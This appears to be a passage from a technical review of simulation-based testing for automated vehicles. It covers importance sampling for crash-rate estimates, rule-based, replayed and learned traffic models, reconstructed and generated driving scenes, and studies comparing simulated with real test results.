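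### Starting from crash reports

Writing programs by hand also limits the tests to situations the tester thinks of. Crash reports describe situations that have already led to crashes, and language models can convert these reports into simulator files. *Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used the language model DeepSeek to process California's reports on crashes involving automated vehicles.

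The model extracts the types, positions and movements of the other road users from each report, and breaks the movements down into thirteen standard actions such as turning or slowing down. Other software finds stretches of road in the simulator's map that fit the description and picks one at random. The resulting scenario reproduces the pattern of events but not the original street.

Ji and colleagues made 33 scenarios in this way, then altered the actors' movements, their physical properties and the weather to produce 4,373. They arranged these in trees, in which each scenario adds one element to its parent. If the car handles the parent scenario but not the child, the added element probably triggered the failure. In tests of Autoware, an open-source driving system, they counted 1,788 unexpected behaviours, which included jerky or needlessly clumsy driving as well as dangerous driving.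 They traced some of these to specific defects in the code.

Crash records can also guide a simulation while it runs. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents a system that looks up past crashes resembling the current traffic scene and uses them to steer the simulated drivers. The paper argues that existing simulations of dangerous traffic distort how people behave and move, and how often different events occur.

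Crash reports are a good source of plausible failures if the tests generated from them are valid. They can't be used by themselves to calculate a failure rate, because they leave out the drives where the same situation arose and nobody crashed.

### Turning dangerous tests into a failure rate

*Importance sampling* lets testers concentrate on dangerous situations and still estimate how often failures occur in ordinary traffic. Testers choose dangerous situations more often than these occur there, then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate.

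Let $x$ be a concrete scenario and $f(x)$ its exposure, meaning its probability density in real operation. This is the density of the distribution that appeared earlier as $P_0$. Let $I(x)$ be 1 if the system fails in $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is the average of $I$ over ordinary traffic:

$$p = \int I(x)\, f(x)\, dx.$$

Now let the tester draw scenarios from another density $q(x)$, called the *proposal*. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ doesn't change the value:

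$$p = \int I(x)\, \frac{f(x)}{q(x)}\, q(x)\, dx \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\, \frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \text{ drawn from } q.$$

So the tester runs $n$ scenarios from the proposal, adds up $f/q$ for those that fail, and divides by $n$.

Suppose the car hits a pedestrian only if she appears less than 5.65 metres ahead, and that this happens once in every 100,000 times the car passes a van. The failure probability is $10^{-5}$, and plain sampling needs about ten million runs for a relative standard error of 10%. The tester instead makes her appear that close in one run out of ten, without changing which of the close distances are more likely than others. Each failure then has the weight

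$$\frac{f}{q} = \frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-1}} = 10^{-4}.$$

Because the weight is constant, the relative error is the same as for estimating a probability of 0.1, which is $\sqrt{0.9/(0.1\,n)} = 3/\sqrt{n}$. A relative error of 0.1 therefore takes $n = 900$ runs. The tester would expect about 90 failures, giving an estimate of $90 \times 10^{-4} / 900 = 10^{-5}$, which is the right answer from about 11,000 times fewer runs.

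With a perfect proposal, every run would fail and a single run would give the exact failure rate. But the tester would already have to know every failure and the rate to build it.

### How the estimate goes wrong

The calculation relies on $f$, which the tester has to estimate from data. Suppose pedestrians step out that close three times as often as the tester estimated. The tester still sees about 90 failures in 900 runs and reports $10^{-5}$, although the true rate is $3 \times 10^{-5}$. The standard error is just as small as before, and more runs would shrink it further without correcting the estimate.

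The proposal can also omit a type of failure. Suppose the car also hits cyclists who ride out from behind the van, which adds $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to the true rate. If the tester's proposal contains no cyclists, the estimate will miss those collisions however many simulations they run.

Including cyclists barely helps if they appear too rarely. If they ride out in one run in a million, 900 runs will almost certainly contain none, and the tester will report $10^{-5}$ as before. If one does appear, its collision has a weight of $2 \times 10^{-5} / 10^{-6} = 20$. That single run adds $20/900$, or 2.2%, to the estimate, which is about 740 times the true rate. In theory the errors balance out over many millions of runs, but the tester chose this method to avoid running that many.

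*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to build the proposal distribution as a mixture centred on the most likely scenarios in each separate dangerous region. The tester has to locate these regions first, so it helps to run a varied search for failures before estimating their rate. The estimate may still leave out any dangerous region that the search doesn't find.

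Since exposure is so hard to measure, some researchers leave it out. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures the volume of the parameter space that is dangerous, and shows that weighting each scenario by its probability turns the same sum into the crash rate. In the van's grid, the car can't stop in 380 of the 1,200 runs, or about 32%. That share would be the same outside a school and on a street where nobody ever steps out. It can help developers compare two versions of a planner, but a version with a smaller dangerous region may still crash more often if it fails in more common situations.

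### Importance sampling in traffic

Real traffic is harder than the van example because a run contains thousands of decisions by other drivers, and the run's weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. If a tester altered the probabilities of 1,000 ordinary manoeuvres and each had a ratio of 0.9, the run's weight would be about $10^{-46}$. Other runs would have enormous weights, and the estimate would be useless.

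Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*), reduced this problem by changing very little of the simulated driving. Their simulated drivers behaved like recorded drivers, except that at selected moments a selected vehicle made a dangerous manoeuvre with a learned probability. They removed the uneventful moments from the data used to learn when to intervene, discarding 99.78% of the steps in their basic motorway experiment.

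In that experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane motorway. The researchers wanted a 90% confidence interval extending no more than 30% either side of the estimated crash rate. Plain sampling needs about 30 crashes to reach that precision, which takes 190 million tests at a crash rate of $1.58 \times 10^{-7}$ per test. Their method needed 91,000 tests on average, about 2,100 times fewer. For trips of 25 kilometres, the reduction was about 940 times.

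Feng and colleagues then tested a real car running Autoware on a motorway test track and on Mcity, an urban test track in Michigan. The car responded to virtual traffic around it. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on the first track and 117 on the second, whereas ordinary traffic would have required a calculated 25 million and 21 million tests. Both acceleration factors exceed 100,000 and are the largest in the paper.

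According to the paper, the method is unbiased only if the proposal distribution can produce every crash that ordinary traffic can. The method varied only the moving objects and the road geometry, so its estimate would not have included crashes caused by low sun or a wet surface.

### Testing competence and crash rate separately

The Michigan group later proposed a separate test for each of the two aims. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), by Liu, Wang and colleagues, describes a competency test, which resembles a human driving test, and a test that estimates the crash rate by importance sampling.

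The competency test grades each scenario by how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision, compared with how hard human drivers brake in similar events. It leaves out trivial cases and those where a collision is unavoidable, and includes more cases from the riskier levels. A car that passes every case earns a certificate with a stated confidence. That confidence depends on the assumption that a car which passes one case will probably pass similar ones, with "similar" defined more narrowly for riskier cases. Li and colleagues' results with eight autopilots cast doubt on this assumption.

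*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Autoware passed 6 of the 14 competency tests in simulation. It had no collisions with people at a marked crossing, but it collided in 79% of the tests where someone crossed elsewhere. These collision rates are not crash rates for real streets, because the researchers deliberately chose more of the difficult cases.

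The crash-rate test required a model of ordinary traffic that included ordinary mistakes. Each simulated driver sometimes fails to notice one of the six nearest road users for a while, and the researchers adjusted the frequency of such errors to match recorded types of crash. The simulated human drivers crashed $2.93 \times 10^{-6}$ times per mile, close to the $3.00 \times 10^{-6}$ in Michigan's records. This agreement is reassuring, but it isn't an independent check because crash records also guided the adjustments.

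Autoware crashed $3.01 \times 10^{-3}$ times per mile, about 1,000 times as often as the human average. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), describes about 3,500 test episodes that took 936 hours on cloud computers. Plain sampling would also have been feasible for a system this unsafe, because ordinary simulated traffic would produce 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles. A car as safe as the average human driver would need about 10 million miles to crash 30 times, so importance sampling saves far more simulated miles when the tested car is safe.

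The crash-rate test also exposed faults that nobody had listed beforehand. For example, Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts. Liu and colleagues reported this to the developers, who fixed it.

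## How is the simulated world produced, and where does it go wrong?

A concrete scenario is a list of numbers that software has to turn into a street scene. At every moment of a run, the simulator calculates where each road user has moved and, if the test includes perception, what the car's sensors would pick up. Engineers have five main ways to do this. Some supply mostly movement and others mostly images, so a simulator often combines two or three.

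### Graphics and physics built by hand

Simulators such as CARLA work much like video games. Artists model the streets, vehicles and people in advance. At each time step, a physics engine calculates how the car being tested responds to its steering and brakes, a set of rules moves the other road users, and a graphics engine draws the view from each camera.

One common rule for drivers, the *Intelligent Driver Model*, sets the acceleration to

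$$a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $v_0$ the speed she would choose on an empty road, $s$ the gap to the car in front and $\Delta v$ the speed at which the gap is closing. The constants are her maximum acceleration $a$, her comfortable braking rate $b$, a minimum gap $s_0$ and a preferred time gap $T$. If the car in front slows, the gap she wants, $s^*$, grows while the actual gap shrinks, so she brakes.

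Creating a new scenario on an existing map takes little work because the tester only changes some numbers. Adding a new street takes more because somebody has to model it. The simulator stores the exact position of every object, which makes runs easy to repeat and score. But Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that rules for simulated traffic reproduce broad traffic patterns better than the variety of individual drivers. Rendered surfaces may also affect a camera-based system differently from real ones.

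### Replaying a recorded drive

In a replay, the software takes every road user's position at each step from a recording, so nobody has to model how people behave. A new scenario requires one recorded drive and the work of labelling it, and all the movements are real. But the recorded road users can't react to the tested car, which can lead to the false collisions mentioned earlier.

Suppose two cars approach a parked van at 10 metres a second, the second 12 metres behind the first. A tester replaces the first car with new software that brakes three seconds earlier than the recorded driver did, at 4 m/s². The recorded follower keeps going at 10 metres a second, so after $t$ seconds the gap in metres is

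$$12 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4\,t^2 = 12 - 2t^2.$$

The gap between the tested car and the car behind it reaches zero after 2.45 seconds. By then the tested car has almost stopped, and the simulator registers a rear-end collision at nearly 10 metres a second. An attentive driver who reacted after one second and braked equally hard would have stopped 2 metres behind the tested car. The collision is not evidence of whether the tested car was right to brake.

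Waymo met this problem when it simulated what its cars would have done if their human operators had not taken over. In an example from *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), an operator sees that a pedestrian doesn't intend to cross, takes control and returns the car to its earlier speed, so the driver behind never has to slow down. If the simulated car keeps braking for the pedestrian, the car behind, replayed as recorded, may run into it. Waymo simulated such overlaps again, with more realistic behaviour from the driver behind, before calling them collisions.

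The choice between replayed and reactive traffic can change many test results. *SimNet* (2021) tested a learned planner with both, and rear-end collisions fell from 60 with replayed traffic to 2 with reactive traffic. Reactive traffic also exposed a fault that replay had hidden. At some junctions, the planner had learned to set off only after the car behind crept forward. In replay, that car always moved as recorded, but when it waited for the planner instead, the planner stayed where it was.

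### Learned road users

Engineers can train a model on recorded drives to predict what each road user will do next. At every step, the model receives the map and everyone's recent positions and assigns probabilities to the possible next movements. The simulator picks a movement for each road user at random according to these probabilities, moves the tested car, and repeats. Once the model is trained, a new scenario needs only a map and starting positions, and each run can turn out differently.

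The weakness of simulated drivers comes from their training data. A recording shows how the driver behind responded to the recorded car, but not how she would have responded if that car had braked earlier. Rahmani and colleagues regard this as arguably the most fundamental challenge for models of interacting traffic. The simulated drivers may behave realistically while the tested car follows its recorded path, then fail to brake when it leaves that path. One driver's error also changes the situation for all the others, and researchers still struggle to keep simulated dense city traffic stable for more than about ten seconds.

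*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) tested several of these models on 2,636 situations in which the automated car turned, changed lanes or changed speed differently from the recording. Replayed traffic collided with the car in 83% of them. The researchers had chosen situations that required a reaction, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary replays. Collisions in which the other road user was at fault averaged 0.98 per situation with replay and 0.14 with the best learned models.

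When the same models also controlled the automated car, the figure was only about 0.01. A model that moves every vehicle also generates the car's next move, so it can steer the others around it. In a real test, separate software drives the car, so the model has to respond to moves it didn't generate.

### Scoring simulated traffic against recordings

Waymo's *Sim Agents* describes a public challenge that provides the best-known measure of how realistic simulated traffic is. Entrants receive a map and one second of recorded movement, then simulate 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Only one real future was recorded, so the scoring software builds histograms from the simulated versions and uses them to estimate the likelihood of the recorded behaviour. For example, if a quarter of a cyclist's simulated speeds fall into the same bin as her recorded speed, the likelihood is 0.25. The final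 score is a weighted average over nine or ten such features, including acceleration, distance to other road users, collisions and red-light violations.

Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. Among the latest published results, *AutoWorld* (2026) reports a score of 0.7865 for its own model and 0.7857 for a rival, RLFTSim. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports 0.3985 for a baseline in which every road user keeps a constant speed and direction. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) found that the rule-based simulator SUMO scored 0.653 under the slightly different 2024 rules.

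These numbers are hard to interpret because the scale has no fixed maximum. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse selected recordings without collisions or departures from the road and submitted the true future 32 times. The true future scored 0.820, and random driving scored 0.454. The leading models may therefore be close to the practical maximum, although that maximum varies with the recordings.

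Simulated drivers can drive badly and still get a high score. Collisions and leaving the road account for half the total score, but each counts only once per run. When Cornelisse added one collision to each of the 32 runs, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.57, but it barely changed when she added a collision at every moment of a single run. The score also ignores timing, so a driver can brake at the wrong moment and still produce the right distribution of speeds.

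The recordings contain errors too. In a sample of 5,000 scenarios, 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% left the road. Cornelisse attributes the collisions almost entirely to faulty labels, since the data come from normal driving. She then scored an imaginary driver who copied the recordings exactly but never collided or left the road. This driver scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

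For a tester, the more serious omission is that the challenge doesn't test how the simulated drivers react to a car that departs from the recording. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the CATK model matched the recordings better than its predecessor SMART but reacted slightly worse. Another model, MTR, strayed further from the recorded paths than its competitor CTG but had less than a quarter as many at-fault collisions with the automated car. Developers who choose a traffic model by its realism score could easily pick the worse one for closed-loop tests.

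### Streets reconstructed from recordings

None of these traffic models produces camera images. One way to get them is to reconstruct a real street in three dimensions from recorded video. In *Gaussian splatting*, a computer represents the street as a huge number of soft, coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. At each step of a simulation, it projects the blobs onto the camera's new position. The colour of a pixel is

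$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j),$$

where $c_i$ is the colour of the $i$-th blob counting from the camera and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity. If the first blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the second 0.5, the first contributes 60% of its colour and the second contributes $0.5 \times 0.4$, or 20%. Neural radiance fields, an older technique, combine colours along each line of sight in a similar way but get them from a neural network.

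Somebody has to drive down each street with sensors before a computer can reconstruct it. Testers can then move the camera and rearrange the vehicles fairly easily. The images look real because they come from real ones, but the recording constrains the reconstruction only from the places where the camera has been. If the tested car passes a van half a metre further out than the recorded car did, it should see a strip of pavement that no camera recorded. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), large departures from the recorded path cause blur, ghosting, missing regions and floating shapes.

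Other vehicles have the same problem. A recording may show only one side of an oncoming car, so if a tester makes the car turn, the simulation shows a surface with holes. *RECAST* (2026) describes how such defects can alter a planner's decision, which changes the tested car's movement and every later image. The planner may brake because of a defect in the reconstruction, and the tester could wrongly blame the planner.

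### Generating the world as the car drives

A world model generates new images instead of rearranging recorded ones. Rahmani and colleagues write the general form as

$$p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t},\, a_{\le t},\, c),$$

which is the probability of the next observation $o_{t+1}$, given everything observed so far, the car's actions $a$, and conditions $c$ such as a map or a written description. The parameters $\theta$ come from training on recorded video. Some models predict which parts of space are occupied instead of predicting images, which suits planning tests but doesn't show who occupies the space or what they intend to do.

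In NVIDIA's OmniDreams, an image-based example, the driving software chooses an action, and a separate simulator updates the positions of the car and everything around it. It then draws a sketch of the scene from the car's viewpoint, with lines for lanes and boxes for road users. The world model turns this sketch, a text description and its memory of earlier images into the next eight frames, and the driving software responds to them.

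The model was trained on about 21,000 hours of recorded driving. Creating a new scenario then takes little work, because a tester can add snow by changing the description or add a lorry by drawing another box. However, running the model requires expensive hardware. One of NVIDIA's GB300 processors generates 68 images a second for a single camera, and 16 of these processors generate up to 105 images a second for a four-camera version.

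If the simulator takes the boxes from a recording, the follower in the earlier example will still drive into the tested car, even though the images are photorealistic.

World models also *drift*. Each new image depends on earlier generated ones, so small errors accumulate. NVIDIA measured this with the Fréchet video distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated video differ from those of real video. A new training method slowed the drift but did not stop it. Over a 20-second run, the distance rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five, compared with a rise from 109.3 to 409.2 under an earlier method.

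In closed-loop tests, the driving model drifts as well. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes how the driving model makes decisions from generated images while the world model builds on its own earlier output, so both move further from anything in the recordings. If the car swerves, a tester may not be able to tell which model went wrong first. Image scores are little help here because they don't measure whether the details that matter for driving are correct, as Rahmani and colleagues note.

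### Convincing scenes that respond wrongly

A sharp, stable video can still show the wrong consequences of the car's actions. If a car slows from 10 to 5 metres a second, after one second it should be 5 metres further from a parked van ahead than if it had kept its speed. Testers need the generated images to show that difference, but ordinary recordings contain only the speed the driver chose.

*Driving World Models Move the Camera, Not the Scene* (Feng and Ao, 2026) uses recorded sensor data to show what a car would have seen if it had driven differently. At half speed, the car would have taken 24 time steps to reach the place it reached in 12 on the recorded drive, so the image and lidar reading from step 12 show what it would have seen of stationary objects at step 24. For a sideways shift, the paper uses a second camera mounted 54 centimetres to the right of the first.

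They then measured how much of the real change appeared in the generated video. Let $\Delta d$ be the true difference in distance to a stationary point under two driving plans, and $\Delta\hat{d}$ the difference between the two generated videos. The *scene response* is

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum \Delta\hat{d}\,\Delta d}{\sum (\Delta d)^2},$$

which is 0 if the scene ignores the plan and 1 if it changes as much as the real one. Real video scored 0.64 to 0.73 at half speed, because the software that estimates distances from images compresses them. The best of five openly released world models scored 0.23, about a third as much. In the example above, the van would appear less than 2 metres further away instead of 5, so a planner comparing the two speeds would see much less benefit from slowing down.

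Researchers can miss this fault because they usually check whether the camera moves as commanded. In the half-speed test, the camera in one model, Epona, travelled 1.18 times the planned distance, but the distances to objects ahead changed only about a quarter as much as in real video. Some scoring methods also rescale the camera's path before comparing it with the command, which removes the speed difference they should detect. Feng and Ao showed that such a method could give a higher score to a real video that did not follow a half-speed command than to one that did. *CausalDrive* (2026) likewise uses the camera's path to show that its model follows commands, but this does not test whether the parked van is at the right distance.

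The fault seems to lie in how the models use the plan. Feng and Ao gave one model, DrivingWorld, real past images from the slower drive, and its scene response rose from 0.19 to 0.61. The response stayed at 0.61 when they replaced the half-speed command with the original speed. The model was continuing the movement in its past images, and the command had almost no effect.

Feng and Ao improved three of the models without retraining them, by first shifting generated images to the planned camera positions and then letting the model fill in only the missing parts. For sideways shifts, the scene then moved nearly as it does in reality. OmniDreams may have less of this problem, because it receives a sketch drawn from the car's new position at each step, but Feng and Ao didn't test it.

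### The Waymo World Model

In February, Waymo (2026) introduced its own world model, which it made by adapting Genie 3 to driving and training it to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. Genie 3 is a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive scenes at 24 frames a second and keeps them consistent for minutes, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*.

Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can change the car's driving, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can alter the layout, including the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also ask in words for a change, such as a different time of day or different weather, or for an entirely new scene.

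Waymo says the model can simulate events its cars have never recorded, including a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. It also says the scenes stay realistic on routes very different from the recorded one, unlike those made with Gaussian splats. The model can convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would detect, and a more efficient version can simulate longer scenes.

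These are the company's claims, illustrated with videos it selected. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation, and none seems to have appeared since. Testing whether the car could safely have gone ahead requires the scene to respond correctly to a new plan, and the five research models failed at this. Waymo's model may do much better, but a viewer can't measure distances from a promotional video. The generated lidar reading of the elephant is also hard to check, because there may be no real recording of one from a Waymo car to compare it with.

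NVIDIA has published more evidence for OmniDreams. In 501 scenes, it ranked four versions of driving software in the same order as a reconstruction-based simulator did. But incidents counted only if the car was within 4 metres of its recorded path, so the comparison provides little evidence about larger departures, which are the main reason to use a world model.

Other companies are connecting such models to their driving software. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) shows 45-second videos from seven viewpoints and describes closed-loop tests with Xiaomi's own system. *ZYT-World* (2026) stresses that generated images should match the number, position and optics of the cameras on the production car. Otherwise the driving software may make perception errors that it wouldn't make on the road.

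### Which method suits which test?

Testers can usually test a planner alone in a hand-built simulator with rule-based or learned traffic, adding a perception error model if necessary. The other road users' reactions matter most here, so before relying on a traffic model, testers should make the car brake early or change lanes unexpectedly and see whether the others respond sensibly. Replaying recorded traffic is good enough if the car stays close to its recorded path and nobody nearby would have had to react differently.

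For testing perception, replaying recorded sensor data is often the best starting point, because real data contain no rendering faults and the test can be open-loop. But replay covers only what somebody recorded. Reconstructions add viewpoints near the recorded ones, and hand-built graphics let testers change one detail at a time, such as the colour of a pedestrian's coat. World models can add weather and unusual objects, such as an elephant, but if the generated elephant gives the wrong lidar reading, a detector's failure to spot it is weak evidence against the detector.

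Testing the whole driving system requires believable sensor data and traffic that reacts. A reconstruction combined with a learned traffic model is a sensible choice near a recorded path. Further away, the reconstruction breaks down and a world model becomes more attractive, but testers should first check that distances change correctly when the car slows down or moves sideways. In the parked-van scenario, a world model that fails this check could still help engineers find out whether the cameras detect the pedestrian in snow, but not whether slowing down earlier would have saved her.

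## How well do simulated results predict real ones?

Engineers can check a simulator by running the same test in simulation and in reality and comparing the verdicts. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* distinguishes two kinds of disagreement: *false confidence*, when the system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and *false alarms*, when it fails in simulation but passes in reality. After a false alarm, engineers may spend weeks looking for a fault that exists only in the simulator.

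Of the 235 studies in the survey, 132 compared simulation directly with reality, but only eight reported pass or disengagement rates. Far more compared images, speeds or paths, and a difference in these does not necessarily change whether a system passes a test.

### One small car, four kinds of test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small car with a camera and a depth sensor round indoor tracks, and built a digital copy of the car and the rooms. They ran their tests in up to four ways:

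- fully virtual, with a simulated car and simulated sensor data;
- simulated sensors, where the real car drove round the real track but its software received images that the simulator drew from the car's tracked position;
- mixed reality, where the software received real sensor data with simulated objects inserted;
- fully real.

They tested two driving systems. One was an end-to-end network trained on nearly 180,000 examples from real laps of the first room to steer from camera images. The other was a modular system that located obstacles with the depth sensor and passed their positions to a planner. The easy course had two obstacles on straight sections. The hard course had one on a bend and another just after it. The third course was in a different room, which was not in the network's training data. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

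| System and course | Real | Fully virtual | Simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

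In total, 7 of the 29 real runs failed (24%), as did 5 of the 29 fully virtual ones (17%), but the failures occurred in different rows. All five virtual failures came from the end-to-end system on the hard course, where the real car never failed, and all seven real failures came from rows where the virtual car never failed. The totals alone therefore make the simulation look more accurate than it was. Mixed reality gave the same number of failures as reality in every row.

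Given the same throttle commands as the real one, the virtual car travelled 0.87 metres too far on a drive of 2.87 metres. Its right turns were fairly accurate, but the radius of its left turns was 45% too small. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that whoever tuned the digital copy used right turns. Using the real car with simulated sensors nearly eliminated these errors, but the end-to-end system still failed all five hard runs, so correcting the motion wasn't enough to remove the false alarms.

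To find out why the modular system failed, Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed its perception and gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The system then passed all eight hard runs both in reality and in the virtual version. The real failures therefore came from perception, and the simulated depth sensor was too good to reproduce them.

The experiments used small cars on simple tracks and a simulator that was not fully photorealistic, so the gap may be quite different for a full-size car. Mixed reality also requires a real car and a real track, so developers can't use it to run huge numbers of tests quickly. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest using virtual tests for early, broad coverage and repeating the critical cases with real hardware.

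Most earlier experiments showed that a gap exists between simulated and real results but did not separate its causes. In 2020, Fremont and colleagues repeated simulated scenarios with a real car on a test track. Stocco and colleagues later compared lane-keeping systems on a small physical car and its digital twin. According to the survey's summary of such work, failures found in simulation may carry over only partially to the matching physical machine.

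### Equal failure rates, different failures

Simulated and real tests can produce the same number of failures even when many of those failures occur in different scenarios. Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios in simulation and repeats all of them in reality. The system fails 20 times in each, but only eight scenarios fail in both.

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 8 | 12 |
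| Passes in simulation | 12 | 68 |

The simulated and real failure rates were both 20%, but the simulation missed 12 of the 20 real failures, and 12 of the 20 failures it predicted were false alarms.

The simulation agrees with reality in 76 of the 100 scenarios, but always predicting "pass" would be right in 80, so a tester needs all four numbers in the table. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* calls for researchers to publish this kind of table, with routine scenarios reported separately from those near the boundary between pass and fail.

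The simulation in this example has some predictive value. Eight scenarios fail both in simulation and in reality, compared with about four expected by chance if the two sets of failures were unrelated. A developer who investigates the simulated failures first will find real faults twice as often as one who picks scenarios at random. A pass is much less informative. Each scenario had a 20% chance of failing in reality before the simulation, and the 80 that passed still have a 15% chance.

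Even the eight shared failures may have different causes in simulation and in reality. In the small-car experiment, the modular system with simulated sensors failed at a different obstacle than it did in reality. This would count as agreement in a table of pass/fail results, but an engineer relying on the simulation to fix the fault would look in the wrong place.

### When the same test gives different results

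Flaky simulators make test results harder to compare. For example, if the timing of messages between the simulator and the driving software varies slightly between runs, the car may brake slightly later and hit a pedestrian it avoided in an earlier run.

Real results also vary between runs. The modular system failed in four of its eight real runs on the hard course. If each run has a 50% chance of failure, two real runs will have different outcomes half the time, and so will a real run and a run in a perfect simulator. To judge a simulator fairly, the tester has to repeat each scenario both in simulation and in reality, then compare that scenario's two failure rates.

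This takes more runs than most experiments include. If the real runs and those with simulated sensors had the same underlying failure rate, a difference at least as large as the observed one (4 failures against 2, in eight runs each) would occur by chance about 61% of the time. For the difference between the real runs and the fully virtual ones (4 against 0), the figure is about 8%. Only the end-to-end system's result on the hard course (0 against 5, in five runs each) would very rarely occur by chance (0.8%). The case for a perception gap in the modular system therefore depends heavily on the test with exact obstacle positions.

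Aliashrafi Jodat looked for conclusions that hold even when test verdicts are flaky. She ran sets of tests ten times and used the results to learn readable rules about which conditions lead to a pass or a failure. The rules changed little between repetitions, and she proposes using them to sort out unreliable verdicts. But a stable rule can still describe only the simulator. Repeating a simulation averages out random variation but not an error that occurs in every run, so the virtual depth sensor would probably still have been too good with 800 runs instead of eight.

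### One detector, real and simulated pictures

Perception tests are easier to compare, because testers don't need to make a real car repeat its movements. In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (2024), Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, ran a small and a large version of the same vehicle detector on real images and simulated counterparts. They scored each frame by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds vehicles, classifies them correctly and puts boxes in roughly the right places.

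Their first comparison used five videos from KITTI, a collection of drives in Karlsruhe, and frame-by-frame virtual copies of them, 2,116 pairs in all. The small detector scored as follows:

| Scene | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Forest road | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Crowded urban area | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Motorway | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Junction, camera mostly still | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Urban road and busy junction | 0.36 | 0.35 |

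The simulation correctly identified the easiest and hardest scenes, but it moved the mostly still junction from fourth place to second. *Spearman's rank correlation* measures such agreement in order. If $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks and $n$ is the number of items, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

provided there are no ties. Here the differences are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 0, which gives $\rho = 1 - 36/120 = 0.7$. The value would be 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

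Some of the difference came from the labels. The people who labelled the real images left out some half-hidden cars, so detecting one counted as an error. The simulator labelled its images automatically, including cars that a person could hardly see. In the crowded urban scene, the large detector had 3,028 apparent false detections on the real images and 913 on the simulated ones, while its misses rose from 345 to 1,681. The virtual copies also left out some cars. A paired comparison can therefore reflect differences between the two sets of labels as well as between the two sets of images.

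For the second comparison, Fokkinga and colleagues rebuilt an Eindhoven junction in simulation and placed vehicles on it at random. They compared 60 labelled real frames with 1,000 simulated ones in each of four conditions.

| Condition | Large detector, real | Large detector, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Daylight, rain | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Night | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Night, rain | 0.61 | 0.59 |

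On rainy nights, the detector's simulated and real scores were nearly identical, but the separate effects of darkness and rain were not. On the real images, darkness alone lowered the score by 0.03, and rain at night lowered it by another 0.15. In the simulation, darkness lowered the score by 0.17, and adding rain raised it slightly. A developer who relied on the simulated results would try to improve the detector in the dark, when the real weakness was rain at night. The real frames for each condition came from a single video, so this weakness may be specific to that evening. The simulation should still have reproduced it, because it was a copy of the same junction in the same conditions.

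### Finding real examples of a simulated failure

A tester who finds a failure in simulation may be able to check it without recreating the scenario in the real world. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to search existing recordings for real images of the same situation. If the perception system also fails on those images, the failure wasn't caused only by the rendering.

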